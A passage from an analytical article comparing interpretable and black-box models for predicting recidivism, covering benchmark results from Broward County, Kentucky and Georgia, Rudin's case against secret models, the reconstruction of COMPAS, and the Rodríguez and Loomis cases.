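| Boosted trees (XGBoost) | Dozens or hundreds of trees | 0.655 | 0.759 |
| Random forest | Dozens or hundreds of trees | 0.658 | 0.753 |
| Explainable boosting machine | A graph for each feature and for some pairs | 0.664 | 0.751 |
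| Additive stumps | Weighted yes-or-no cuts, 28 of them in Kentucky | 0.651 | 0.748 |
| CART | One tree, up to 5 levels deep in Broward and 10 in Kentucky | 0.613 | 0.746 |
| Logistic regression (ridge) | A weight for each feature | 0.670 | 0.745 |
| PSA | Seven factors | 0.605 | 0.711 |
| RiskSLIM | Three items worth one point each | 0.624 | 0.708 |
| COMPAS | Secret formula | 0.631 | Not available |

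Complex models had no advantage in Broward County. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine tied for the highest AUC, and the explainable boosting machine was close behind. AUCs typically varied by about 0.02 between test groups, so the order of the top few models means little. Wang and colleagues classify logistic regression with this many terms as non-interpretable, although each weight is easy to read.

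In Broward County, the largest apparent advantage for a complex model was in predicting drug charges within six months, where XGBoost scored 0.698 and the best interpretable model scored 0.672. But only 4 per cent of people had such a charge, or about 16 in each test group. When Wang and colleagues refitted the models using only the features both places recorded, RiskSLIM scored 0.719 on the same outcome and XGBoost scored 0.686.

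The explainable boosting machine ranked people better than COMPAS by 3.3 points, while RiskSLIM ranked them about as well as COMPAS. The PSA did worse than all three. The new models were again trained on data from Broward defendants, unlike COMPAS and the PSA. Arnold Ventures, which created the PSA, partly funded the study.

### A small but consistent lead in Kentucky

On data from 250,000 people, XGBoost had the highest AUC on all twelve outcomes. The table compares it with RiskSLIM and the explainable boosting machine, which was the best interpretable model on every two-year outcome. The last column gives XGBoost's lead over the best interpretable model at six months.

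| Kentucky outcome | Share within two years | XGBoost | Explainable boosting | RiskSLIM | Lead at six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any offence | 20.4% | 0.759 | 0.751 | 0.708 | 0.012 |
| Violent | 3.4% | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.744 | 0.004 |
| Drug | 8.7% | 0.749 | 0.740 | 0.708 | 0.015 |
| Property | 3.9% | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.761 | 0.009 |
| Felony | 9.6% | 0.784 | 0.776 | 0.757 | 0.011 |
| Misdemeanour | 15.6% | 0.744 | 0.735 | 0.701 | 0.014 |

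Wang and colleagues describe differences of about one point as smaller than the uncertainty, and conclude that interpretable models bring "no practical loss in accuracy". The word "practical" is defensible, since XGBoost would put only about 8 more pairs of people out of every 1,000 in the right order when predicting any offence within two years. But XGBoost's lead is probably real, because it is always ahead, and on ten of the twelve outcomes the gap is larger than the typical variation between test groups.

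Some of XGBoost's lead may come from tuning. Wang and colleagues tried six combinations of settings for XGBoost on the Kentucky data but only one for the explainable boosting machine, because it was slow to fit.

The interpretable models that came close to XGBoost are harder to read than the others. An explainable boosting machine can have a graph for every feature, and a tree ten levels deep can have 1,024 endpoints, too many for anyone to take in. Additive stumps are a better compromise. They trail XGBoost by 1.1 points, and their 28 cuts, which come from 14 facts about a person, fit on one page. But the weights have several decimal places, so a clerk would need a calculator to add them up.

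RiskSLIM is simple enough to memorise. Its Kentucky score for any offence gives one point each for having at least two, at least three and at least five prior arrests. Totals of 0, 1, 2 and 3 correspond to risks of 12, 27, 50 and 73 per cent. The score cannot rank people with fewer than two prior arrests, because they all get 0, whatever their age or the kind of offence. RiskSLIM trailed XGBoost by 5.1 points on this outcome and by between 2.7 and 6.9 points across all twelve. A very short model did lose accuracy here, although it ranked people almost as well as the PSA, which Kentucky's courts were already using.

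The models RiskSLIM produced on the Kentucky data were also more stable than those CORELS produced on the Broward data. For two of the six two-year outcomes, RiskSLIM produced the same score on all five training sets, and for the other four it did so on four of the five.

### Moving a model to another place

Courts often use a risk tool built elsewhere. To measure the cost, Wang and colleagues trained each model in one place and tested it in the other, using only shared features. These are the AUCs for any offence within two years:

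| Model | Broward, trained there | Broward, trained in Kentucky | Kentucky, trained there | Kentucky, trained in Broward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.669 | 0.615 | 0.739 | 0.664 |
| Random forest | 0.657 | 0.619 | 0.752 | 0.701 |
| XGBoost | 0.659 | 0.617 | 0.757 | 0.689 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.663 | 0.612 | 0.750 | 0.704 |
| CART | 0.629 | 0.595 | 0.746 | 0.626 |
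| RiskSLIM | 0.622 | 0.568 | 0.704 | 0.649 |

Every model did worse, by 3 to 12 points, when tested on data from outside the jurisdiction where it was trained. This drop is several times XGBoost's lead over the explainable boosting machine, so a court would gain more from fitting a model to local records than from choosing a complex one.

Age is one likely reason. Reoffending was most common between the ages of 18 and 29 in Broward County, but peaked in the early to mid thirties in Kentucky. RiskSLIM's Broward score gives one point for being 31 or younger, one for a charge in the past three years and one for at least four prior misdemeanour charges. A 24-year-old whose only prior arrest was for a single misdemeanour last year gets two points and a predicted risk of 50 per cent. The same person gets no points on the Kentucky score and a predicted risk of 12 per cent.

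Part of the loss has causes other than geography. The two datasets define reoffending differently, one by charges and the other by convictions. The Broward County training data also covered fewer than 2,000 people, so a model trained on it would probably have done worse than a Kentucky model even if the two places had been identical.

Simple models did not consistently transfer better than complex ones. CART lost 12 points when trained in Broward County and tested in Kentucky, while the explainable boosting machine lost fewer than 5 and scored slightly higher than the random forest. The PSA, whose designers used about 1.5 million cases from some 300 jurisdictions, scored 0.711 in Kentucky, higher than any model trained in Broward County. An agency with few records of its own may therefore do better with a broad national tool than with a model from one distant county.

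### Released prisoners and Dutch offenders

Two earlier studies also found little benefit from complex models. Zeng, Ustun and Rudin (2017) used records of American prisoners released in 1994, and made yes-or-no predictions with SLIM, the point-score method that preceded RiskSLIM. SLIM was about as accurate as the complex methods, but standard tree methods did worse. A poor result from CART, a standard tree method, therefore does not show that every interpretable model would do badly. CART was also the weakest model for most outcomes in the small Broward group, but in Kentucky, with far more data and deeper trees, it nearly matched the explainable boosting machine.

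The other study, by Tollenaar and van der Heijden (2013), used Dutch data. Wang and colleagues cite it alongside Zeng's study as evidence that black-box models have no clear advantage in predicting reoffending. The Dutch study is useful support because Rudin, who co-wrote both American studies, did not work on it.

### The Georgia forecasting challenge

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, held a contest to forecast arrests among people released from prison on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes the data and results. Teams received the records and outcomes of 18,028 people and made forecasts for another 7,807. They first forecast who would be arrested for a new felony or misdemeanour within a year. In later rounds they forecast arrests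 in the second and third years among people who had not yet been arrested.

The agency scored forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for an arrest and 0 otherwise. If a team gives someone a 30 per cent risk, the squared error is (0.3 − 1)², or 0.49, if police arrest that person and 0.09 if they don't. Lower scores are better. Giving everyone a 50 per cent risk, which requires no information about them, always scores 0.25. The only student entry in the first year did worse than that, scoring 0.389 for men, according to the National Institute of Justice.

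Men made up 88 per cent of the test group. These are the Brier scores for them:

| Forecast | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent for everyone | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| The average rate for men | 0.215 | 0.188 | 0.164 |
| Best averages by sex, race or age | 0.210 | 0.186 | 0.162 |
| Fourth-placed small team | 0.192 | 0.169 | 0.153 |
| First-placed small team | 0.192 | 0.166 | 0.152 |
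| First-placed large team | 0.190 | 0.154 | 0.146 |

In the first year, the best entry's score was 9.5 per cent lower than the score of the best forecast based on demographic averages. The published scores for women in that year are hard to interpret. About 21.9 per cent of the women in the test group reoffended, so forecasting the training group's rate of 20.6 per cent for each of them should score 0.171. White and colleagues report 0.193 for that forecast. If 0.171 is right, the winning score of 0.172 was no better than using the training group's rate.

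Even for men, the winners' margin over the demographic averages is weak evidence of whether complex models predict better, because those averages ignore criminal history, which a simple point score would use. The National Institute of Justice attributes the winners' lead to both the extra data and more advanced methods, which it says include regression, random forests and neural networks. A fair test would have included a short rule list or point score built from the same records, but the agency's comparison had neither.

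*A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports* (White, Rief and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 winning papers and found no single best modelling strategy. Seven teams added outside data, such as census figures and measures of traffic and access to food, but most reported only small gains. According to the review, the differences between winning scores had no practical importance and often appeared only at the fifth or sixth decimal place.

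That description does not fit the second year, when the best large team scored 0.154 for men and the fourth-placed small team scored 0.169. The gap is almost half the winner's lead over the demographic averages. It could reflect a better model, but it could also come from the inputs. From the second round on, teams also had information on each person's supervision, such as the average number of delinquency reports a year. Those averages covered all three years, so a forecast for the second year could draw on events from that year and the next. No parole officer could have had those figures at the time. The first round's test data did not include them, so that round is the best guide to real forecasting.

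A separate prize for fairness also affected the scores. For that prize, the agency multiplied 1 minus the Brier score by 1 minus the gap between the false positive rates of black and white parolees, counting any forecast of 50 per cent or more as a prediction of arrest. A team that kept every forecast below 50 per cent would have no false positives and so no gap. Wheeler (2021) wrote in *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* that his team had deliberately biased its predictions to meet this constraint, so its Brier scores may understate its model's accuracy. He and his teammate later published *An Open Source Replication of a Winning Recidivism Prediction Model* (Circo and Wheeler, 2025).

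### Small trees on the Georgia records

Babbar and colleagues tested falling trees, which put the riskiest people first, on 16,264 of the Georgia parolees, using 14 features. The falling trees misclassified 30.5 per cent of test cases, compared with 31.1 per cent for falling rule lists and 30.4 per cent for ordinary sparse trees. The falling trees missed fewer reoffenders than the rule lists, 12.6 per cent compared with 18.3 per cent.

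The paper doesn't name the outcome, but it was probably arrest at any time in the three years. About 58 per cent of the contest's training group were arrested in that period, so the trees' 69.5 per cent accuracy would be about 12 points higher than that of predicting arrest for everyone. If the outcome had been arrest in the first year, predicting that nobody would be arrested would have been right about 70 per cent of the time, so an algorithm that minimises mistakes would have been unlikely to build a tree.

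Babbar and colleagues also ran SORTeD, another program that finds near-best sparse trees, with two penalties for size. The trees misclassified 30.6 per cent of test cases when each extra leaf had to correct about 65 mistakes, and 29.8 per cent when it had to correct about 26. Keeping the trees very small therefore raised the error rate by about 0.8 percentage points. The experiment included no random forest or boosted trees on these records, so it does not show how much more accurate a complex model could be.

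### A clear win for a complex model

In the same paper, a complex model was much more accurate than an interpretable one on medical data. Babbar and colleagues predicted which intensive-care patients would die, using data on 3,148 who died and an equal number who survived. The best falling tree was 71 per cent accurate. XGBoost was 73 per cent accurate with the same yes-or-no features and 78 per cent with the original numbers.

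The seven-point gap is too large to be chance, with about 1,260 patients in the test group. A larger sample does not explain it either, since the study had slightly fewer people than the usual Broward file. Five of the seven points came from giving XGBoost the exact numbers, an advantage McTavish and colleagues had not found on the Broward data. The features were each patient's worst readings in the first 24 hours, and small differences in those readings may matter in a way that the difference between eight and nine prior arrests does not.

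## Whether interpretability costs accuracy

The intensive-care data show that a complex model can beat a readable one by a wide margin. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that such cases are much rarer than most researchers assume, and that courts have no need of black boxes. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. On recidivism data, interpretable models predict as well as black boxes.
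2. The same is generally true of structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables whose columns stand for things a person understands, such as age or income, unlike the pixels of a photograph.
3. Secret or complex models introduce errors that simple ones avoid, and the people they affect find them harder to challenge.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore use interpretable models.

The evidence so far mostly supports the narrow claim that interpretable models predict recidivism as accurately as black boxes, though boosted trees had a small lead in Kentucky. The broader claim covers structured data in general, including credit and medicine, and the results for intensive-care patients are a counterexample to any strict version of it. Courts don't need the broader claim, because a judge can prefer an interpretable model if it predicts reoffending as well as a random forest does.

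Rudin calls it a myth that there is "necessarily" a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and one dataset on which an interpretable model matches a black box is enough to refute that. She also writes that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on structured data. Only a count across many datasets can test how often they do.

### Reasons to expect ties

DARPA, the US military's research agency, once illustrated the trade-off with a chart in which accuracy falls smoothly as models become easier to explain. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. Comparing CART, from 1984, with a modern neural network could produce a similar slope, but it would not show how well the best interpretable model performs today.

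Her own example is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair tickets and cable accounts from the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained more by correcting mistakes in the data that it noticed when reading its models. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they fix the dataset in advance. But a team could clean the data with a readable model and then fit a black box to it, so the example supports using interpretable models during development more than using one as the final model.

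In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black-box model to predict loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on these data, and an additive model from her group won a prize.

She also doubts that black boxes find patterns that readable models must miss. If a pattern improves a black box's predictions, a readable model might find it too, if the researcher chooses a suitable form. For example, suppose people reoffend when exactly one of two facts is true of them. An additive model can get at most three of the four combinations right, while a tree with two levels of questions gets all four. If the outcome depends on whether an odd number of ten facts are true, a tree needs 1,024 endpoints, although a person can state the rule in one sentence. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware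 Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares readable models with boosted trees on 40 tasks, including 16 artificial ones with combined effects of this sort.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers still assume a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), for example, states that accuracy tends to fall as explainability rises, and illustrates this with a chart of model families.

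*XNNTab* (2025) reports macro F1 scores for seven datasets. Macro F1, given here out of 100, is higher when a model finds more of the cases of each outcome and raises fewer false alarms. XGBoost beat both logistic regression and an ordinary decision tree on all seven. Its lead over the better of the two ranged from 1.5 to 19 points, with a median of 3.6. These gaps probably overstate the accuracy lost by using a readable model, because logistic regression and ordinary trees are not the best readable models available.

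The paper also introduces a neural network, which it classes as fully interpretable. XGBoost beat this network on six of the seven datasets, by 0.4 to 6.4 points, and lost narrowly on the seventh. A person could hardly redo a neural network's calculations by hand, so the smaller gap depends on a broad definition of "interpretable".

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports a second comparison, in which an additive model with smooth curves had an AUC of 0.900, 1.7 points lower than the black box's 0.917. The paper suggests that users can keep the black box and explain its predictions afterwards, because on its data the explanations lost little of what the additive model would have shown.

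The same paper also describes a mistake of the kind that worries Rudin. During development, its researchers found that the obvious way to read the output of the explanation method LIME reversed every explanation, so that a factor raising the prediction appeared to lower it. They added an automatic check for this. A defendant who received such an explanation could not easily tell whether anyone had made that check.

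Other work suggests that interpretability does not reduce accuracy. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026) evaluated modern additive models in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) describes their analysis as strong evidence against such a trade-off. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets, but included no black boxes, so their results cannot show whether interpretability reduces accuracy. On the 79 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes, no method was consistently the best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which would do best. An agency that finds one interpretable model inaccurate has therefore learned little about the others. Methods that search for very small models took much longer to fit than the others.

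*Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) summarises two further studies. In one, on 16 drug-research tasks, combinations of many models were more accurate than single trees and rule lists, but only by a limited amount. The other, on public policy problems, found no direct trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and found that interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

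The loss of accuracy evidently ranges from nothing to several points, depending on how large a model the researcher considers readable. This evidence is consistent with Rudin's claim that interpretable models often match black boxes, but an agency can't assume that they will match on its own data.

### Objections to the recidivism results

If outcomes are noisy and the useful features are few, every method will reach the same accuracy limit, and a tie on such data cannot show that black boxes are unnecessary elsewhere. This is a good reason not to use the Broward data to support the general claim, but it doesn't weaken the narrow claim, because a court has to predict from the same noisy records. Rudin's group even argues that noise makes accurate simple models more common. The objection is stronger if better records are within reach, because a county that kept reliable data on jobs, housing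 and treatment might find that a complex model was more accurate.

Some of the ties also came from tests that put the black box at a disadvantage. In the CORELS experiment, for example, the random forest received the same coarse yes-or-no features as the rule list. But the gap in accuracy stayed small in later tests on data from Broward County and Kentucky, where boosted trees received the full numeric values.

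Two equally accurate models can still differ in how well they rank people and how well calibrated they are. Interpretable models can do well on both, but RiskSLIM's three-item score for Kentucky ranked people clearly worse than boosted trees did. An agency that needs to rank people finely can therefore rely on an additive model with dozens of terms to match a black box, but not on a score short enough to fit on a card.

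It is unclear whether anyone can really read those larger models. John (2025), in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models*, argues for restraint in calling them interpretable, because different sets of curves can produce the same predictions. If two features nearly always rise together, no one can tell from the data how much of the effect belongs to each. A defendant could still check the arithmetic, but should not read a feature's curve as its true effect on crime.

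### A secret model that may be simple

Rudin's definition of a black box covers both complexity and secrecy, which can occur separately:

| | Published | Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Simple enough to follow | CORELS rule list, Public Safety Assessment | Probably COMPAS |
| Too complex to follow | Random forest with public code | A company's unpublished neural network |

COMPAS was designed by experts, not produced by a standard machine-learning algorithm. Rudin writes that, judging by its documentation, it would be interpretable if Northpointe published it. Her paper nevertheless compares the three-rule CORELS list with COMPAS and its "130+ factors", which can give the impression that a simple model has matched a complex one.

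Interpretable models tie with COMPAS, so Broward County would lose no measurable accuracy by refusing to buy a secret formula. The tie does not show that complexity is useless. Secrecy and complexity also have different remedies. Northpointe could end the secrecy of COMPAS by publishing its weights, but a random forest would still be unreadable after publication.

One argument for secrecy is that people would game a published score. Rudin replies that a well-designed score rewards real improvement, so trying to get a better score should do some good. Her reply is more convincing for credit scores than for crime predictions, since nobody can change their age or past arrests. Defendants could lie about their friends or drug use if they knew how much those answers counted, but that is also a reason to prefer models that use only official records.

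### An attempt to reconstruct COMPAS

According to Northpointe's manual, the equation for the violence score subtracts a fixed amount for each year of age and another for each year of age at first arrest. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (journal version, January 2020), Rudin, Caroline Wang and Beau Coker tested whether the scores in Broward County fit this description.

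They reasoned that every other input can only raise the score. The lowest score at any age should therefore belong to someone with no record whose first arrest is the current one. For such people, current age equals age at first arrest, so if the equation is right, a plot of the lowest scores against age should be a straight line.

The plots curved instead. Rudin, Wang and Coker approximated each curve with straight segments:

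| Score | Age range | Fall in the lowest raw score per year of age |
|---|---|---|
| General recidivism | Up to 33 | 0.056 |
| | 33 to 50 | 0.033 |
| | Over 50 | 0.021 |
| Violent recidivism | Up to 22 | 0.205 |
| | 22 to 35 | 0.070 |
| | 35 to 48 | 0.040 |
| | Over 48 | 0.026 |

By this estimate, a 20-year-old with a clean record has a general score of about −1.30, and a 60-year-old with a clean record about −2.79. If medium risk starts at −0.40, as it does for the composite group in Northpointe's manual, the 20-year-old would need 0.9 more points from other answers to reach it, and the 60-year-old would need 2.4.

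The reconstruction relies on about 100 people for each score. It also assumes that, at most ages, someone in the data has the lowest possible value on every other input. The researchers could check this for criminal history, but they had none of the 22 questionnaire items on work, education and drugs. Because the two ages are equal for the people on the curve, the curve shows only their combined effect, not how much each contributes. That is still enough to cast doubt on the published equation, since two straight-line effects would add up to a straight line.

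Rudin, Wang and Coker subtracted the age curve from each COMPAS score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with little success. Adding race hardly helped. For the general score, it lowered the typical error of boosted trees only from 0.521 to 0.506. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are accounted for.

This contradicts a ProPublica regression that found that black defendants got higher scores than white defendants of similar age and record. ProPublica sorted ages into three bands. On the reconstructed curve, the lowest general score falls by about 0.87 between ages 25 and 45, which is more than the width of the medium range in Northpointe's manual. Black defendants in the data were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, so some of the apparent effect of race could have been an effect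 of age within a band. An earlier version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* said that ProPublica assumed a straight-line effect of age. The published version corrects this, and readers can check the correction against ProPublica's released code.

The new analysis does not rule out that COMPAS uses information closely tied to race. Most of the score remained unexplained, and the missing answers about work and schooling could account for much of the unexplained part. The researchers acknowledge that only Northpointe can verify their hypotheses.

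### Suspected errors in the scores

Rudin, Wang and Coker also found people whose violence scores looked too low for their records. One had 22 arrests and 40 charges, including armed robbery and battery on police officers, but scored 1 out of 10. Another, who also scored 1, had a past charge of attempted first-degree murder and was later charged with kidnapping and armed sexual battery. The researchers suspected that staff had entered the wrong data or left some out, but they could not confirm this without the formula.

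Some of these scores may be correctly calculated, since the formula can give an older person with a violent record a low score, as it does for the 51-year-old in Northpointe's manual. A judge might find that just as troubling as a typing error. Outsiders can't tell whether the formula or a typing error produced a particular score, because COMPAS is secret.

Rudin estimates that if staff get 1 per cent of answers wrong, more than half of 130-item questionnaires will contain a mistake, and the figure is 73 per cent if errors are independent. But the violence score uses at most 26 of the items, and only 23 per cent of people would have a mistake in at least one of those. With a two-input model, 2 per cent would. A short model does reduce mistakes, but much of the gap in the original comparison comes from questions that don't affect the risk score.

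### Northpointe's reply and the rejoinder

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in the same journal. Rudin, Wang and Coker quote and answer the reply's main points in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020).

Jackson and Mendoza wrote that the manual's equation was "a clearly informal description" for practitioners, and that transformations of the variables were beyond its scope. Rudin and colleagues took this as a sign that they had been right about age, and asked how a reader was supposed to know the equation was informal. Their rejoinder is persuasive on this point, because Northpointe did not defend the straight-line formula and anyone who relied on the manual would have misunderstood the score.

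Northpointe also described the model as a logistic regression with a small set of transformed features. Rudin and colleagues asked why, if that was true, the company had fought in court to keep the model secret and why counties needed to buy it. The researchers had no evidence that the transformations made COMPAS more accurate than public alternatives.

Northpointe said that Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests, and one arrest can lead to several charges. Rudin and colleagues repeated part of the work with arrests and found a clearer relationship between the general score and criminal history, so the wrong counts at least partly explain why they had not found a clear one before. Northpointe also objected that they had kept age at first arrest among the inputs when they tested whether age still mattered. They answered that they had looked for a separate effect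 of age at first arrest and found none.

Jackson and Mendoza accused Rudin and colleagues of confusing complexity with secrecy, and noted that the search method behind CORELS is itself complex. The researchers replied that only the finished model has to be readable. A defendant can check three rules without knowing how a computer found them.

Northpointe said that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, logic and scoring process. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that the person being scored is not part of the agency. They welcomed Northpointe's attempt to make its model public under a patent, which would help defendants most if it disclosed the weights.

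### Glenn Rodríguez's parole

Glenn Rodríguez was 16 when he took part in an armed robbery in which a car dealership employee died. Twenty-six years later, in July 2016, a New York parole board refused to release him, citing his high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had gone ten years without a disciplinary infraction. Rebecca Wexler, a lawyer who worked with the Legal Aid Society, described his case in Washington Monthly in 2017.

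Rodríguez found that a prison employee had answered "yes" to question 19, which asks whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues". He could not calculate what difference this made, so he compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. When staff changed another man's answer to that question from "yes" to "no", that man's score fell from 8 to 1.

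The earlier version of *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* says that Rodríguez could not show that the error had affected his score. In Wexler's account, he made a strong case that it had, and the employee agreed in writing that the answer should change, but nobody issued a new score. In January 2017 he went before the board again with the old score, and this time the board granted parole.

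The score in this case predicted misconduct in prison, not reoffending, so it has no bearing on the accuracy figures from Broward County. A published formula would not have prevented the mistake either, because question 19 asks for an opinion. But Rodríguez could have used the weights to work out the mistake's effect in minutes, instead of relying on other prisoners to share their files.

### Loomis v. Wisconsin

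Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's permission. COMPAS rated him high risk, and he received a six-year prison sentence. Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, partly because being male might have raised his score. Northpointe would not reveal how the formula treated sex.

In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled unanimously that judges may consider COMPAS at sentencing, within certain limits. Reports that include a score must warn the judge that Northpointe treats the formula as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. The court stressed that the score is only advisory. In a commentary quoted by Rudin and colleagues, Duke law professor Brandon Garrett objected that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does.

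COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current crime is, so a judge has to consider that separately. A judge who doesn't know this may assume that the score already includes it, and so give the score the wrong weight. With a published point score, the judge could see what was missing.

ProPublica tested the accuracy of COMPAS by comparing scores with later charges. *Pandora's Algorithmic Black Box* (2019), a law review article, therefore overstates the effect of secrecy when it argues that society cannot test the accuracy of such tools. But outsiders cannot test whether a particular person's score is right, which was the question for Rodríguez and Loomis.

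The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in 2017, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place. Equivant cites that ruling as support for using risk assessments at sentencing, and Severson's 2026 study still lists sentencing among the decisions COMPAS is used for. In New York, the parole board must explain departures from a score, but this requirement does not give prisoners the formula.

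As Wexler proposes, courts could protect trade secrets with protective orders that let the defence examine a formula but not pass it on. The maker of STRmix, a program for analysing DNA evidence, already offers defendants access to its code on these terms and says it has more than half of the American market.

### Readable models can also be unfair or misused

Rudin, Wang and Coker tested a rule that predicts reoffending for everyone aged 24 or under and nobody else. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for black defendants than for white ones, because the black defendants were younger on average. The rule is completely transparent, but it fails the test ProPublica used to judge COMPAS unfair.

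Rudin and her co-authors think the example shows that transparency improves the argument about fairness, because people can debate whether a court should use age. But Alexandra Chouldechova argued in the commentary *Transparency and Simplicity in Criminal Risk Assessment* that bias from unrepresentative data may be no easier to detect in a simple model than in a black box, and that people can use simple statistics on a model's results to find unfairness without seeing its formula. Rudin and her colleagues replied that in many real cases a readable model makes bias much easier to find.

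Both are partly right, since finding a difference in error rates requires outcomes, but a readable formula helps explain it.

A simple formula does not prevent careless use either. In San Francisco, someone entered too low a figure for a defendant's criminal history into a short, public point score. The court released the defendant, who killed a bystander before trial. The formula's simplicity made the mistake easier to trace afterwards, but nobody caught it in time.

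### Rudin's proposed rules

Rudin suggests that governments could ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. The seller would have to show that no such model exists. She also offers a weaker rule that would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

The ban's effect would depend on how close two models must be to count as equally accurate. In Kentucky, boosted trees led the explainable boosting machine by 0.8 points of AUC. If regulators ignored gaps of up to one point, the ban would exclude boosted trees, but only if regulators also accepted the explainable boosting machine's dozens of graphs as interpretable. If they allowed no gap, boosted trees could be used. The reporting rule needs no such threshold, because a court would see the size of the gap and decide whether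 the extra accuracy is worth using a model that defendants cannot check.
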